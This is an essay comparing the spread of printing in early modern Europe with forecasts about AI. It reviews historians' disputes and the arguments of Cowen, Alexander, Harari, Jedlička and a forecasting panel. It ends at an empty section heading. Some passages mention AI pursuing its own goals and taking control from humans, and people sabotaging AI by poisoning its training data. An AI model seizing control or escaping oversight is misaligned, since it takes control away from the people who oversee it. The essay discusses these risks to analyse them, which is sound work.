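# What historians' disputes about printing show about predicting AI from past technologies

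## What happened in Europe after the printing press, and what is a forecast by analogy?

Printing with movable metal type began in Europe around 1450, in Johannes Gutenberg's workshop in the German city of Mainz. By 1500 printers were at work in most of the large cities of western Europe. Over the next three centuries the continent went through the Reformation (the split of western Christianity into Catholic and Protestant churches), a series of religious wars, the rise of modern science and the French Revolution. People often use this history to predict how artificial intelligence will affect society. Some say that the press brought religious war, others that it brought science and the Enlightenment, and others that nobody at the time could have foreseen its effects. Historians dispute all of these claims. Following their disputes requires some basic facts about the machine, the business,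 the number of books and the order of events.

### Gutenberg's workshop

Before Gutenberg, Europeans had paper and screw presses and printed from carved wooden blocks, and East Asians had been printing for centuries. His workshop mainly added a way to cast letters in metal. In the method that later became standard, a craftsman cuts a letter in reverse on the end of a hard metal punch and hammers it into a softer copper bar. The dented bar, called a matrix, goes into a hand-held mold. The craftsman pours in a molten alloy of lead, tin and antimony, which hardens almost at once into a piece of type. The same matrix can make thousands more. A compositor arranges the type into a page, a pressman coats it with an oil-based ink that clings to metal, and the press forces a sheet of paper or vellum (prepared calfskin) against it. Afterwards the type goes back in its case to be reused.

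Gutenberg himself may not have had the reusable matrix. In 2001 the physicist Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the librarian Paul Needham compared scans of repeated letters in an early printed papal document and found differences that a single matrix should not produce. They suggested that he cast his type in molds, made of sand or something similar, that broke after one use. Other scholars read the evidence differently.

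Printing reduced the work of copying books. A scribe's hundredth copy takes as long as the first, whereas a printer does much of the work before printing the first sheet. One early printer boasted that a day's printing yielded more than a year of copying by hand, and the University of Oxford's *The Gutenberg Bible* accepts that ratio as about right. Our World in Data repeats a calculation from the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein. In 1483, a Florentine press charged three florins to produce 1,025 copies of Plato's dialogues, while a scribe would have charged one florin for one copy. That makes the printed copy 341 times cheaper to produce. Book prices fell much less. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* (2020), a study of whether printing broke with earlier trends, includes one estimate that the real price of Dutch books fell about fivefold between 1460 and 1550. Buyers presumably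 still had to cover paper, transport and unsold copies.

### Why early printers ran out of money

The workshop's main product was a Latin Bible of 643 large leaves, which four compositors set at the same time. The work required a lot of money long before it earned any. Gutenberg borrowed 800 guilders from Johann Fust, a moneylender, and around 1452 Fust put in another 800 to become a partner, according to *Gutenberg and his time in data*. In 1455 Fust sued for 2,026 guilders, including interest. According to White (2018), in *The Gutenberg Bible, 550 Years after Gutenberg*, Gutenberg replied that much of the money was an investment Fust had made at his own risk. The court sided with Fust.

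Gutenberg seems to have had enough buyers for his Bible. In a letter of March 1455, quoted by Rylands Collections (2025), Enea Silvio Piccolomini, the future Pope Pius II, reported an edition of 158 or 180 copies and wrote that buyers had come forward for all of them before the volumes were finished. White has traced surviving copies and fragments to early owners across Germany and as far away as England, Scandinavia and Hungary. This evidence points against the popular story that Gutenberg failed for lack of customers. The historian Ada Palmer told that story in a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*, saying that he printed 300 Bibles in a small landlocked town and sold seven. His loss seems instead to have come from a quarrel with Fust about who bore the costs. According to History of Information, a reference site,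 it is unclear whether Fust even got the press, and Gutenberg was printing again before 1460.

Palmer's explanation fits Rome far better. Conrad Sweynheym and Arnold Pannartz, two Germans who had brought printing to Italy in 1465, ran out of money in March 1472 with their capital tied up in unsold books. Their appeal to the pope, described in Rylands Collections (2023), listed 12,475 volumes in 37 print runs. About 10,000 of the volumes were unsold, according to History of Information. The printers may have inflated the totals. They gave 275 copies for nearly every edition, but a 1471 letter cited in *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* gives 200 for one of them. Still, their trouble was real. At least six other printers had issued books in Rome by 1473, and the city had too few readers for them all. A printer had to pay for the paper and labor of a whole edition in advance,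 and the few hundred people who wanted a given Latin text were scattered across Europe. Hardly any trade there yet had a way of distributing mass-produced goods.

### How the trade spread

Gutenberg's associates and apprentices carried printing out of Mainz, and more printers left after soldiers sacked the city in 1462. The podcast episode *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, from History of the Germans, dates the first presses to 1459 or earlier in Bamberg, 1465 in Cologne, 1469 in Venice, 1470 in Paris and 1476 in London. Output grew slowly at first. By History of Information's count, about 325 to 350 editions survive from the years up to 1469, more than 400 from 1470 and 1471, and nearly 800 from 1472 and 1473. Production of handwritten books dropped sharply in the 1470s.

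Venice became the capital of the printing trade partly by accident. In 1469 the city gave one printer, Johannes of Speyer, a five-year monopoly. He died within months, the councillors did not renew it for his brother, and competitors quickly entered the market. Primary Sources on Copyright, a documentary archive, argues that Venice would never have become the fastest-growing publishing center in Europe had he lived. Nearby mills also made cheaper and better paper, as Simon Fraser University's *Too Big to Fail* points out, and ships left for every port in the Mediterranean. In Palmer's illustration, a Venetian printer with 300 Bibles could give ten each to thirty captains bound for thirty cities. Book fairs such as Frankfurt's later spread books by land. A printer arrived with a thousand copies of one title, swapped with other printers, and went home with a few copies each of two hundred titles.

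By 1500 about 150 Venetian presses had produced more than 4,000 editions, over twice the known output of Paris, according to the New York Academy of Medicine's *The Culture of Venetian Print*. But printing there was still a risky way to make a living. Anyone could open a print shop, and Kikuchi's *Competition and Collaboration in the Venetian Book World* (2021) describes printers complaining to the authorities about the competition while the cost of paper kept using up their capital.

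Printing for the Church was a safer source of income. Between 1499 and 1500, a printer made 7,291 copies of books for the Spanish monastery of Montserrat. The *Census* records that in the same period he also printed 142,950 indulgences (certificates remitting punishment for sin) for the living and 46,500 for the dead. Palmer dates the first reliable profits to the 1490s, while History of the Germans describes a slump around 1500, when indulgences and schoolbooks kept the industry alive. The two accounts do not agree well, but in both, the press was about forty years old before printing became a dependable business.

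### How many books?

AI Impacts and Our World in Data both take their long-run figures from *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (2009), by the economic historians Buringh and Van Zanden. The rounded numbers below come from the data behind Vikidia's chart *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800*, which reproduces the paper's estimates. The numbers leave out Russia and Ottoman Europe.

| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books |
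|---|---|---|
| 6th | 14,000 | |
| 7th | 11,000 | |
| 8th | 44,000 | |
| 9th | 202,000 | |
| 10th | 136,000 | |
| 11th | 212,000 | |
| 12th | 769,000 | |
| 13th | 1.8 million | |
| 14th | 2.7 million | |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million |
| 16th | | 217 million |
| 17th | | 532 million |
| 18th | | 984 million |

On these estimates, printers in their first half-century made more books than scribes had made in the previous thousand years. The table also shows manuscript output rising from the eleventh century onward and nearly doubling between the fourteenth and the fifteenth, so demand for books was growing before the press. AI Impacts calculates that the doubling time of output shortened from 104 years to 43. The data points are fifty or a hundred years apart, so we can infer little from this about any particular decade.

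Buringh and Van Zanden estimated the number of manuscripts by scaling up a sample of surviving volumes and correcting for the regions and periods it under-represents. AI Impacts considers the result very fragile because it depends on so many corrections. For printed books, Buringh and Van Zanden counted titles in library catalogs and multiplied by an assumed average print run, which rises from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 in 1500 and 1,000 in 1800. They made no allowance for lost editions that left no record, and Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century* repeats their warning to treat the figures as low.

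Print runs are the weak point in estimates of how many books were printed. More than 28,000 fifteenth-century editions survive in at least one copy, but the *Census* found contemporary evidence of the print run for only about 250. Those runs average just under 600 copies, and most were large orders from churches and governments, so they are probably bigger than normal. Scholars who multiply editions by copies per edition get totals from eight million to more than twenty million items for the fifteenth century. Nobody knows how many editions have been lost entirely. A notary's record shows that at least 228 copies of one edition of Boiardo's poem *Orlando innamorato* existed in May 1484, and none survives. Cheap print fared worst. Bibliopolis' *The survival chance of books* mentions later Dutch almanacs, a genre with print runs of 10,000 or more, of which no copy remains. The table leaves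 out much of this material anyway, because it counts only books of more than 49 pages.

Errors of this size would not change the broad picture. The sixteenth-century printed total is about eighty times the fourteenth-century manuscript total. If scribes made three times as many books as estimated, and printers made only half as many as estimated, the ratio would still be about thirteen.

### The order of events

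The table below counts from 1455, when the Bible was complete or nearly so.

| Event | Date | Years after 1455 |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Luther's theses against indulgences, the usual starting date of the Reformation | 1517 | 62 |
| Peak of the European witch trials | about 1560–1630 | 105–175 |
| French Wars of Religion | 1562–1598 | 107–143 |
| Thirty Years' War, fought mainly in Germany | 1618–1648 | 163–193 |
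| Isaac Newton's *Principia*, on motion and gravity | 1687 | 232 |
| The *Encyclopédie* of Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert, a landmark of the French Enlightenment | 1751–1772 | 296–317 |
| Start of the French Revolution | 1789 | 334 |

Someone judging the press by its results in 1500 would have seen none of this. The French wars began a little over a century after Gutenberg's Bible, and the Revolution came 334 years after it.

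A long gap does not rule out a causal link, because some causes work slowly, but it leaves room for other causes. Between 1455 and 1618 Europeans also colonized the Americas, rebuilt their armies around gunpowder and lived through a long rise in prices. The length of the gap also depends on which kind of print one counts from. Palmer treats printing as one technology with a series of applications, beginning with books, followed by pamphlets in the 1510s and then newspapers. The gap between the pamphlets and Luther is only a few years, so anyone arguing from timing has to specify which kind of print they mean.

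### Forecasting by analogy

Forecasting by analogy means predicting how one case will turn out from how a similar case did. Suppose a woman's builder promises her a new kitchen in six weeks. Her neighbor's kitchen took fourteen, so she expects hers to run late too. The neighbor's kitchen is the source case, the past case she argues from, and her own is the target, the case she wants to know about. If the neighbor's builder lost a month to rotten floorboards and her own floor is concrete, she has found a disanalogy, a difference that bears on the conclusion. A difference in cupboard color isn't a disanalogy, because it doesn't affect the schedule.

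One neighbor is weak evidence, so she asks around and hears about twenty kitchens in her town, twelve of which took longer than ten weeks. Those twenty are her reference class, the set of past cases from which she takes a frequency. That frequency, 60 percent, is the base rate. She can start from it and adjust for whatever is different about her own job. Estimates that start from the plan tend to be less accurate. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students guessed 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, and took 56.

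She still has to choose which class of past kitchens to compare hers with. Kitchens in houses as old as hers may finish late more often than kitchens in the town as a whole, while her builder's last three may all have finished on time. Each class gives a different base rate, and there is no general rule for choosing the right one. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

The last concept is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the supposed cause. Her neighbor blames the fourteen weeks on an imported worktop that arrived five weeks late. To check, she has to ask how long the job would have taken if the worktop had arrived on time. If the electrician was away for four of those five weeks and nobody could have gone on without him, the late worktop delayed the job by only one week. Nobody could observe the job with the worktop on time, so she has to reconstruct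 it from other evidence, such as the electrician's diary. The answer affects her forecast, because if she buys a local worktop to avoid the delay, she should expect to save one week, not five.

The arguments about AI use printing in Europe as the source case to predict what will happen with AI, the target. The counterfactual for judging printing's effects is a Europe that kept using scribes and woodblocks after 1450, where manuscript output was already rising. Printing is only one case, so it can't provide a base rate for how often new technologies have similar effects.

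## What do people predict about AI from the history of printing?

An argument from printing to AI needs a premise about what the press did, a similarity between the press and AI, and a conclusion about AI. People who make the argument tend to state the premise and the conclusion but leave the reader to work out the similarity. Historians dispute most of the premises, but even with a true premise, the argument fails if the similarity is wrong or the conclusion doesn't follow.

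### Nobody foresaw it, so go ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) in answer to people who think advanced AI may kill everyone. He argued that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and he thinks the same of fossil fuels and fire. Cowen credits the press with making the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but he also lists terrible effects, including the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, the Wars of Religion and the bloody seventeenth century. Even so, he thinks anyone replaying world history would choose to have the press.

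He assumes that AI is a radical technological change of the same kind, and concludes that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism". In his view, every specific story about the long run is improbable, including the one in which AI kills everyone, and people who argue themselves into such a story suffer from an illusion of predictability. He thinks their arguments so often end in disaster because destruction is easy to describe and nobody can describe in advance how the parts of a working future society would fit together. His practical advice is to "take the plunge", though he supports work on AI safety and has helped to fund it.

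The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), where MR stands for Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog. The fallacy is to reason that we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. Alexander looked for a better argument in Cowen's post and considered three.

Perhaps Cowen means that things hardly ever kill humanity, so without strong evidence we should keep our estimate near that low base rate. Alexander replies that the base rate depends on which past events we count. If we count a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, the rate is zero. If we count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species succeeded a less intelligent one, and assume that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time, the rate is 100 percent. Users of the forum LessWrong call this kind of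 dispute "reference class tennis". Cowen puts AI in a class with printing and fire but doesn't argue that this is the right class.

Cowen may instead mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has about a 1 percent chance. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, or missionaries, or long dead, or they might kill us all. Anyone could make the danger look arbitrarily small by thinking up more harmless possibilities. The counting only works if the possibilities are equally likely, and nobody has shown that they are. Finally, Cowen may mean that we should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander's counterexample is the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors found no studies showing that the virus spread between people and told the public to relax.

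Alexander put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33 percent. He also holds that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance of being true, so total ignorance would produce a higher estimate than his. This rule has the same weakness as counting starship scenarios, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The chance of extinction would be 50 percent if the options were extinction and survival, but 25 percent if they were extinction, decline, stagnation and progress. But Alexander doesn't need the rule for his main objection, which is that if nobody can predict anything, nobody can predict that the risk is small.

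Cowen has another reason for going ahead, which Alexander mostly passes over. Cowen imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He sees no prospect of international cooperation, and thinks that if Americans wait, they may get a Chinese version of the same problem. Whether or not he is right, this argument would be just as strong if the printing press had been a disaster. And if printing does show that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, it also casts doubt on Cowen's own expectation that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad.

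Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied to Cowen's post almost line by line. He agrees that the press was good, as were nearly all inventions of the past ten thousand years, and he would apply Cowen's reasoning to the AI systems of early 2023. But he doubts that the effects of such inventions were entirely unpredictable. He argues that someone who watched humans master fire could have predicted that they would multiply and dominate other animals, without knowing the details. He guesses that people in the 1440s could have made good broad predictions about printing too, but he gives no example of anyone who did.

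His larger objection is that a press is a tool people use, whereas an AI more intelligent than people could pursue its own goals and take control of the future. If so, the good record of past tools is little evidence of how AI will turn out. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* (2024), Mowshowitz later sorted the arguments that such an AI would turn out well into thirteen kinds, ranked them roughly from most to least plausible, and put arguments from uncertainty twelfth.

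### Printing press or atom bomb

In his opening remarks at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI on May 16, 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked what kind of innovation AI would be. He asked whether it would be like the printing press, which he said had spread knowledge widely, empowered ordinary people and led "above all, to greater liberty", or more like the atom bomb, a huge breakthrough whose terrible consequences he said still haunt us. He said that nobody in the room knew, and that the answer was partly up to the American people.

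Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke soon afterwards and compared AI to the printing press. "We think it can be a printing press moment," he said, adding that people had to work together to make it so. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), places this in his opening statement, so he wasn't answering a direct question from Hawley.

Hawley's choice leaves out the possibility that a technology leads to both liberty and dread. Cowen says the press led to both modern science and *Mein Kampf*, so it doesn't fit either of Hawley's descriptions. Hawley also doesn't explain why the press led to liberty and the bomb to dread. One difference is that private shops all over Europe could run a press, while only a few governments could build a bomb. If that is the reason, the useful question about AI is how many people will control it, which can be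 studied directly.

Altman's sentence is closer to an ambition than a forecast, since he said what AI could become. He then suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for the most capable models. This fits oddly with his appeal to the printing press, because early modern rulers licensed printers too, largely to stop books they disliked, and Hawley was praising the press for spreading knowledge and power beyond such rulers. The proposal may still be a good one.

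Later in the hearing, the senators asked about jobs. Altman said the effects were very hard to predict, as they had been in earlier technological revolutions, but he expected the jobs of the future to be far better. Cowen likewise calls the details unforeseeable but expects the overall effect to be positive. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman, accepted that past technologies had always brought new professions, but he thought AI would be different and would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs. He didn't know whether that would take ten years or a hundred.

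### Printers also sold witch-hunting manuals

The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses printing to argue against the kind of hope Hawley expressed. In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, he criticizes what he calls the naive view of information, the idea that more information leads people toward the truth. One of his main counterexamples is the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), a manual for finding and prosecuting witches by the friar Heinrich Kramer. It first appeared in the 1480s and went through many editions, whereas Copernicus's book arguing that the Earth moves around the Sun sold poorly, by Harari's account, when it came out in 1543.

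Harari argues that the printing press could spread delusions as easily as discoveries. He credits modern science to institutions such as scientific academies, whose members looked for errors and corrected them. He concludes that with AI, too, a free flow of information won't produce truth by itself, and that societies will need strong institutions to catch mistakes.

How much historical evidence he needs depends on the conclusion he wants to draw. He can refute the claim that freer information always brings truth with a single popular and harmful book, and nobody doubts that printers sold the *Malleus*. To predict that AI will spread more error than knowledge, he would need to know how much of what people read was false, how much of it they believed, and how both compared with the age of manuscripts. To predict persecution, he would need to show that the book led to trials that wouldn't have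 happened otherwise, which historians dispute. His case for institutions rests mostly on the first conclusion, which is the most modest, so it could hold even if the *Malleus* had little effect.

Harari himself points out that AI, unlike a printing press, can write books and decide which ones to print. He takes this as a reason to worry more about AI than about earlier information technologies. He may well be right, but the difference also limits what we can learn about AI from printing, because no press ever did what worries him most.

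### Print, the Thirty Years' War and organized conflict over AI

Philosophers and AI researchers have described futures in which people gradually lose control to AI as it takes over more of the economy, culture and government. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in these scenarios hardly resist. He thinks history makes such passivity unlikely, and printing is one of his examples. The press created new ways for information to circulate, which became a major condition for the mass spread of Reformation ideas and for public challenges to religious authority. He adds that the early adoption of printing is "plausibly implicated" in the long series of European conflicts that followed, including the Thirty Years' War. He expects these dynamics to recur with AI in modified form.

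In Jedlička's account, people respond to what they think a technology means for them, whether or not they are right. Activists and leaders turn these interpretations into shared identities and goals, groups organize around them, and opponents organize in response. With AI, he imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or autonomy to it. Governments might prevent this by redistributing the gains or protecting some human roles. He cites hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and strikes in the creative industries as early signs of resistance. He also notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than the workers earlier machines displaced.

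The "social singularity" of his title is the point at which the mere expectation of superhuman AI sets off a reaction strong enough to redirect AI's development. This could happen before superhuman AI exists, and might even prevent it. The printing case doesn't illustrate this, because the Thirty Years' War wasn't a reaction to expected advances in printing.

Jedlička is careful to call his historical analogies heuristics. He says that AI need not repeat any precedent, and he gives no probability or date for a conflict. Still, his support from printing is thin. He cites Eisenstein for the link between print and the Reformation, but no historian for the further link to the Thirty Years' War, which began 163 years after Gutenberg's Bible.

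Jedlička's scenario also differs from the conflict between Catholics and Protestants because its loyalists and radicals fight over AI itself. Catholics and Protestants used print to argue about religion, and both sides wanted presses. His other examples fit much better. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s, because they objected to what the machines were doing to their work. But these revolts were small next to the Thirty Years' War, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. His precedents support a forecast of protests and sabotage better than one of large-scale war.

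Cowen and Jedlička both connect printing with the wars of religion. Cowen counts the wars among the harms worth accepting for printing's benefits, while Jedlička sees in them a pattern that might return. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often recovered from damage done by new technologies, but people can only look back on disasters that somebody survived, and he sees no guarantee that we would be as lucky with an AI more intelligent than ourselves.

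### A level nine technology

The Forecasting Research Institute uses printing in a more limited way, as a measure of size. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", who have done exceptionally well at predicting world events. In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale from the forecaster Nate Silver's book *On the Edge* (2024). Silver named it the Technological Richter Scale, after the scale for earthquakes. Mowshowitz quotes his definitions, and the upper half looks like this:

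| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year | Post-it notes, the VCR |
| 7 | One of the leading inventions of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
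| 10 | The start of a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking control from humans |

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first surveys of the panel, known as LEAP, which had 339 experts. On average, the experts saw a 32 percent chance that AI would reach at least level 9, meaning an impact at least as large as printing's, and the public saw a 22 percent chance. When LEAP asked again in April and May 2026, the experts gave 35 percent to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' total for levels 9 and 10 was therefore 35 percent, compared with 31.5 percent for superforecasters.

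The experts' answer to the printing question barely changed in nine months. Among people who answered both times, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The most common expert view is that AI will be about as important as electricity, one level below the printing press.

The scale doesn't measure whether a technology is good or bad. Silver puts nuclear weapons on the same level as printing, so Hawley's two possible futures would both count as a nine. LEAP asked separately whether AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive. In the 2026 survey, 57.5 percent of experts, 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 42 percent of the public expected it to be somewhat or very positive.

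Silver also intends each level to be ten times as powerful as the one below. If we take that literally, about four-fifths of the impact that the experts expect on average comes from the 11 percent chance they give to level 10, so most of it depends on AI having a greater impact than printing did. Mowshowitz finds it hard to imagine AI stopping at level 9, because an AI that powerful would presumably soon help to build a level 10 AI. The experts evidently disagree, since they give level 9 more than twice the probability of level 10.

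A more basic problem is the 2040 deadline. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about eighteen years before the end of 2040. By the end of 1473, eighteen years after Gutenberg's Bible, printers had produced roughly 1,500 editions that survive today, and the first printers in Italy had just run out of money, with thousands of books unsold. A panel looking back from 1473 might have given the press a six or a seven. It gets a nine now because of what people did with it over the following centuries. Panelists who rate AI by its effects up to 2040 are comparing two decades of AI with several centuries of printing. Those who also count the effects they expect later are answering a different question, so the two groups could give different numbers even if they agree about everything that will happen.

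The panel has underestimated the speed of AI before. In its first surveys, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30 percent, and another quarter put it above 81 percent. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and at the time mathematicians had solved only one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

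The median expert gave the event a 60 percent chance and it happened, so the forecast wasn't wrong in that sense. The timing is more surprising, because a 60 percent chance spread evenly over fifteen years comes to about 6 percent a year, and the event came within about a year. This is only one question, but something similar happened in the spring of 2026. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year, AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

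That doesn't mean we should raise the 35 percent by much. The mathematics and software questions are about what AI can do, while the Richter question is about what it does to society. With printing, there was a long gap between the two. Gutenberg's workshop could produce a magnificent Bible by 1455, but the trade took another forty years or so to become dependable. If AI spreads that slowly, faster progress in the laboratory would make little difference to its Richter level in 2040, and if it spreads much faster, the history of printing is a poor guide to when AI's effects will arrive.

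People who use the history of printing to predict AI's effects differ in which effects of printing they pick and how long a period they consider. A period ending in 1648 includes the religious wars but not Newton's *Principia*. Extending it into the twentieth century adds both modern medicine and Hitler's *Mein Kampf*.

| Who | Outcome of printing | Period | Good or bad? | Conclusion about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
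| Cowen | Science and industry, religious wars, totalitarian writings | 15th to 20th century | Good on balance | Distrust all specific forecasts and go ahead |
| Hawley | Wider knowledge and greater liberty | None given | Good | It could resemble the press or the atom bomb |
| Altman | None given | None given | Good | It can be a "printing press moment" if people work together |
| Harari | Witch-hunting manuals alongside science | Late 15th to 17th century | Bad without institutions that correct errors | Free information won't bring truth by itself |
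| Jedlička | The Reformation and the Thirty Years' War | 15th century to 1648 | Disruptive | Organized conflict is plausible |
| Forecasting Research Institute, using Silver's scale | A permanent change in the course of history | No end date | Not part of the scale | Experts give a 35 percent chance of an impact at least as large by 2040 |

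## Did printing itself make knowledge more reliable and science possible?

Tyler Cowen's claim that the press made the scientific revolution possible has a serious historical argument behind it. In *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe* (2005), the American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein recalls looking in the early 1960s for a survey of what printing had changed and finding that nobody had written one. *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968) was her first attempt, which she expanded into the two-volume *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Her best-known critic, the historian of science Adrian Johns, argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that the press did not make books reliable, and that printers, authors and readers had to do so themselves.

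### More books on one shelf

According to Eisenstein, a hard-working copyist produced two books in a little under a year, while an early printed edition usually ran to between 200 and 1,000 copies. Historians call the wider spread of each text dissemination. Eisenstein thought this term obscured the more important effect, that each reader could bring together more texts. A scholar who once had to travel from library to library could now buy many books and compare them at his own desk.

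Comparison was useful because the old texts disagreed. Duffy (2000) explains in *The Unacknowledged Revolution* that a reader with only a few manuscripts could imagine that the ancients had known nearly everything and that careless copyists had garbled it, while a reader who compared several ancient authors could see that they contradicted one another. Because early printers mostly reissued old books, some historians had concluded that these printers did little for new theories. Eisenstein replied that new theories may have come from reading the old books side by side.

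Her argument depends only on errors becoming easier to notice once more people owned conflicting books. She did not claim that the books were true. Printers issued a great deal of magic and alchemy. A collection of mystical writings supposedly by an Egyptian sage, Hermes Trismegistus, went through fifteen editions before 1500, and scholars did not show that it dated from Roman times until the early seventeenth century. Printers also reproduced ancient and medieval maps while most readers had never seen the more accurate charts that sailors drew by hand.

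### The same page everywhere

The next step is standardization. Suppose each copyist introduces twenty new mistakes into a long astronomical table. After ten successive copyings it contains about two hundred, and a reader in another city, whose copy was made through a different series of copyists, has a different two hundred. A printer may make as many mistakes as any copyist, but nearly all the copies in an edition of 500 have the same ones. Anyone who finds them can publish a list, and every owner can correct the same lines.

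Such lists of errata are some of Eisenstein's best evidence. Erasmus could publish one in the sixteenth century, which Saint Jerome, working with scribes, could not have done. Printing could also spread a mistake through a whole edition, as it did in 1631, when the king's printers in London left the word "not" out of the Bible's commandment against adultery. Eisenstein accepted that early printed copies were not perfectly identical, since variants arose at the press. But they were close enough for readers in different cities to argue about the same diagram or page. To attract customers, printers also added title pages, page numbers and indexes, which made it much easier to look things up and cite them.

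But the advantage lasts for only one edition. The next printer sets the type again, often from the first printer's book, and adds his own mistakes.

### Fixity

Eisenstein used "fixity" to mean the stability of a text that exists in many identical printed copies, and she thought preservation was possibly the most important thing printing did. Manuscripts burned, rotted and wore out, and each new copy added errors, so scholars spent much of their effort recovering what earlier scholars had known. She argued that it was "permanence that introduced progressive change", because scholars could start adding to a text once it was safe in hundreds of copies.

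One of her examples is Lucretius' poem *On the Nature of Things*, which describes a world made of atoms. In 1417 the book-hunter Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of it that later vanished. She considers the poem insecure until a printed edition came out in 1473, followed by thirty more before 1600. This slightly overstates the danger, because two ninth-century manuscripts also survive in Leiden, but thirty-one editions are still much harder to lose than a few manuscripts.

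Fixity combines three properties: a text survives, its copies match, and its content is correct. These do not always occur together. The copies of the 1631 Bible matched, but the text was wrong. One edition of Boiardo's *Orlando innamorato* disappeared even though hundreds of copies had been printed. Much of the later dispute is about which of these properties a press provides.

### What Copernicus and Tycho could compare

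Astronomy is the hardest test of the argument because the major change in theory came before the major improvement in observation. The historian Thomas Kuhn had written that astronomers' data did not change in any potentially revolutionary way until half a century after Copernicus's death in 1543. Eisenstein answered that Copernicus, born in 1473, lived while printers were transforming the data available to readers. Although he had few new observations, he had far better access to old ones than earlier astronomers did.

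In her 1979 book, she made the same point about Tycho Brahe, the Danish nobleman who measured the positions of the planets more accurately than anyone before the telescope. Earlier astronomers had also watched the sky carefully, but she argued that Tycho, unlike most of them, had two sets of planetary tables, based on different theories and calculated centuries apart. In 1563, aged sixteen, he watched Jupiter and Saturn pass close to each other. The older tables had the date wrong by about a month, and the newer ones, which used Copernicus's mathematics, by a few days. Tycho decided that astronomy needed better measurements.

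Eisenstein also cites the newer tables in her reply to Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, two French historians of the book. They had pointed out that Copernicus's work did not reach a second edition until 1566, and took this as evidence that printing did not speed up the acceptance of new ideas. Eisenstein replied that Erasmus Reinhold had published tables based on the work in 1551 and that astronomers used them widely. This answers the objection only in part, because an astronomer could calculate with Reinhold's tables without believing that the Earth moves. Their popularity shows that Copernicus's methods spread quickly, not that his theory did.

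Johannes Kepler, who later worked out the planets' orbits from Tycho's measurements, credited the flood of new writing with creating a new theology, jurisprudence, medicine and astronomy. Frasca-Spada and Jardine quote him in *Books and the Sciences in History*. He also gave some of the credit to remarkable conjunctions of the planets, so his opinion about causes should be treated with some care.

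In 1979, the reviewer for The New York Review of Books found Eisenstein's thesis about science "at least probably true". Anthony Grafton, a historian of Renaissance scholarship, was less convinced. According to excerpts in Whiki's *Grafton 1980*, a page of reading notes, he objected that she had worked from other historians' books rather than from archives, and that facts were "pulled out of shape" by the force of her argument. He also thought she understated how well a text could keep its form before printing.

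Good evidence supports his last point. Booksellers at medieval universities such as Paris and Bologna rented out checked master copies in sections, so that many students could copy from the same source. This reduces the contrast between scribes and printers but doesn't remove it, because the system served the standard textbooks of large universities, where demand was high enough to pay for the checking. An astronomer who wanted an unusual set of tables had to take whatever copy he could find.

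### Why Tycho built his own paper mill

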